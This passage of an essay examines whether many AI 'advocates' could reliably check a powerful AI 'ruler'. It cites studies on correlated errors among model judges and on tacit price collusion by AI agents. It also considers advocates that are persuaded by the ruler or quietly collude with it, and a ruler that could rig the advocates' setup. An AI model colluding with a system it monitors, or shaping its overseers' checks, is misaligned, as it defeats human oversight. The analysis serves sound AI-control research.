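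Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to fail together less than once. Even when the nine were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli estimates how many independent judges a group of k is worth with

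k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for none to 1 for identical errors. With r at 0.391, the nine judges were worth about 2.2.

The same standard statistical formula gives only a rough idea of what a hundred advocates would be worth, because Kohli applied it to votes in a sentence test, which is very unlike a search for lies.

| Correlation between advocates | Equivalent number of independent advocates | Chance that all stay silent |
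|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 17 | 42% |
| 0.391 | 2.5 | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% |

A correlation of 0.05 would be low for current models, and it would still waste most of the hundred advocates.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that the average correlation between models' errors doesn't determine how likely they are to all fail at once. Suppose the ruler tells four lies equally often. The first fools all three of a family's advocates, and each of the others fools a different one. Each advocate then misses half the lies, and any two both miss a quarter, as they would if their errors were independent. If instead the first lie fools nobody and each of the others fools a different pair, those rates stay the same, but the share of lies that fools all three falls from a quarter to zero. Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330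 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs. The size of that gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number.

AI models may also grow more alike as they become more capable. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so the study measured similarity beyond what accuracy alone would produce. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The study also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, after allowing for accuracy. An AI judge similar to the ruler might therefore favour the ruler's case without conspiring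 with it.

Choosing advocates from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection. On questions both got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a modest reduction in correlation achieves so little. If two checkers each accept a false claim with probability p, and r is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both accept it is

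p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p at 25%, reducing the correlation r from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both models are wrong only from 13% to about 11%. In one test, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation by that amount, and the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different way of reading the models' internal states, that rate rose slightly. Making each advocate more accurate may help as much as choosing advocates from different makers.

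Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that works without knowing the right answer. An auditor asks two advocates separately whether the graves lie above the waterline and whether they lie below it. If both advocates say yes to both questions, both have made a mistake. But if both consistently say "above" when the graves are below, the check misses this error.

These measurements are probably too optimistic about a dishonest ruler. A ruler that knew its critics' shared blind spots could choose lies they would all miss, whereas the test questions weren't chosen to fool the models. More advocates would also raise more false alarms. If each of a hundred independent advocates wrongly accused an honest ruler 1% of the time, at least one would do so in 63% of honest decisions. The families would need accusations that somebody can easily check, such as one that gives the location of a grave.

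### Prices that rise without an agreement

Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors keep prices high without agreeing to. Each learns that cutting its price would start a price war, so none does. Experiments with AI pricing agents come close to testing Drexler's conditions, because researchers can change how many agents there are, how similar they are and what information they have.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to maximise a seller's profit over many rounds but did not tell them to cooperate. The table shows how far prices ended up above the competitive level.

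| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two similar, patient agents | 22% |
| Three | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A language model and a simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |

Most of these results support Drexler. Collusion weakened when there were more than three sellers and when agents differed in patience, information or type. But the last row is a bad sign for the valley, because a difference in model size hardly reduced prices. The larger model led and the smaller one followed. A ruler and a weaker advocate might settle into the same roles, with the ruler's responses showing which objections it will tolerate.

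Having five sellers does not always bring prices down to the competitive level. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by the same model chose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and prices stayed 12% to 32% above that level.

Drawing advocates from different makers would not reliably prevent collusion either. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets of four sellers for 200 rounds. Each seller was a small model from one of four providers, and the sellers could not communicate. When the same model ran all four sellers, Claude's markets captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, Gemini's 72%, DeepSeek's 24% and GPT's none. Customers did not benefit from GPT's result, because its prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Mixed markets were on average no less collusive than uniform ones, and only the market with one seller from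 each provider was clearly less so. But no market with two or more GPT agents settled, which suggests that a few uncooperative participants can disrupt an arrangement that suits the rest.

Lee cites some evidence from real markets, a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software but not when only one did. Telling agents not to collude is an unreliable remedy. Keppo and colleagues found that agents responded to such instructions, but in another experiment that Lee describes, a ban in the instructions failed and outside enforcement worked.

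An advocate could collude with the ruler by objecting less, much as sellers collude by keeping prices high. Suppose an advocate finds that the ruler quickly grants small requests but delays everything when anyone questions the survey. After fifty disputes, the advocate might ask only for memorials and better compensation. It would have made no secret deal, and each settlement would look reasonable. Economists can compare sellers' prices with a competitive level, but nobody knows how many objections a loyal advocate would have made. The families would therefore need critics that had never dealt with the ruler to examine some of the same cases. Brin's rewards for exposing a rival could also make advocates less likely to stay silent, provided that the ruler did not hand out the rewards.

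### An advocate that comes to agree with the ruler

An advocate may also stop objecting because the ruler has convinced it. For example, it might read the survey, compare it with old parish maps, and conclude that the family has misremembered and the graves are safely above the waterline. This is honest agreement, and if the advocate is right, it helps the family by telling them early.

From outside, this can look like collusion. The family could ask what evidence changed the advocate's mind and then test the answer. If the advocate relied on a map, an auditor could give a fresh copy of the advocate the same file, with the map altered to show the graves below the waterline. The copy should now object, and if it still agrees, the advocate had some reason other than the map. The test can expose a false explanation, but an advocate that honestly relied on a forged map would pass it.

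If an advocate always stops arguing once the ruler convinces it, the ruler can silence an objection by persuading the advocate, whether or not the objection is sound. Suppose that 80 of every 100 decisions by the ruler are right, and that it can convince the advocate that 76 of these and 12 of the 20 wrong ones are right. The advocate would then be convinced 88 times and mistaken in 12 of those cases, or about 14%, which is only a little better than the ruler's overall error rate of 20%. If the advocate dropped every case in which it was convinced, 12 of the 20 wrong decisions would go unopposed, and a more persuasive ruler could raise that number to 20.

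But if the advocate opposes every decision whatever it believes, people can't use its objections to work out which decisions are wrong. It may also have to defend claims it thinks are false, and listeners who find out will trust it less when it speaks for the next family.

The two duties are easier to reconcile if different AI systems perform them. The advocate should tell the family privately that it now agrees with the ruler, why, and what evidence would change its mind again. The family can then drop the objection, ask for another advocate or go ahead anyway. If it goes ahead, the advocate can make the best honest arguments for the family's case, presenting it as the family's view and not vouching for claims it no longer believes. Independent critics with no client can publish their own judgement of the survey, so the public doesn't have to guess what the advocate thinks.

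Even if an advocate accepts all the ruler's factual claims, it has no reason to drop the family's separate objection that the ruler has no right to flood their graves.

### If people can build a trustworthy advocate, why not a trustworthy ruler?

This objection applies to the whole idea of advocates. Making a loyal advocate about as capable as the ruler requires knowing how to make a superintelligence loyal, and anyone who knew how could make the ruler loyal and do without the advocate. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the 2022 discussion. He argued that people who understood AI systems well enough to know which would side with them could bargain with a single system, or build one that they knew would cooperate.

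Drexler's answer is that a group can be more trustworthy than any of its members. A ruler has to be trustworthy about everything it controls, whereas a hundred advocates need only one that notices the lie and reports it. Suppose a method of making AI loyal works 70% of the time. A ruler built with it has a 30% chance of being disloyal. If ten advocates came from ten methods that each worked 70% of the time and failed independently, the chance that all ten were disloyal would be

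0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about 1 in 170,000. But if the ruler and all ten advocates came from the same method, and it either worked for all of them or for none, every advocate would be disloyal whenever the ruler was. The families would have loyal advocates only when they didn't need them. The research on shared errors suggests that real systems would be well short of full independence, although it measured mistakes and not loyalty.

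An advocate's job is also narrower than a ruler's. Checking a survey for missing graves has a clear result that people can verify, unlike governing a society well. A disloyal advocate would also do less damage than a disloyal ruler, because it can lose only one family's case and the family can replace it, while nobody can dismiss a ruler that could ruin everyone. People could therefore reasonably accept advocates that they would never trust to rule. This reply is convincing for tasks such as finding graves, where a limited system may be good enough. It is weaker if exposing the lie takes an advocate as capable as the ruler, because people would then have to trust another superintelligence.

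Drexler also assumes that people control what each system learns and whom it can contact. An established ruler could take over those choices. It could supply every family's advocate from one model, let the advocates talk freely with each other, and keep the same ones in place for decades. Each choice would have an innocent explanation, such as lower costs or better service, but together they would recreate most of the conditions that make collusion easy. Drexler proposed using limited systems early, to plan and to test defences, before anyone had to face a stronger system they could not control.
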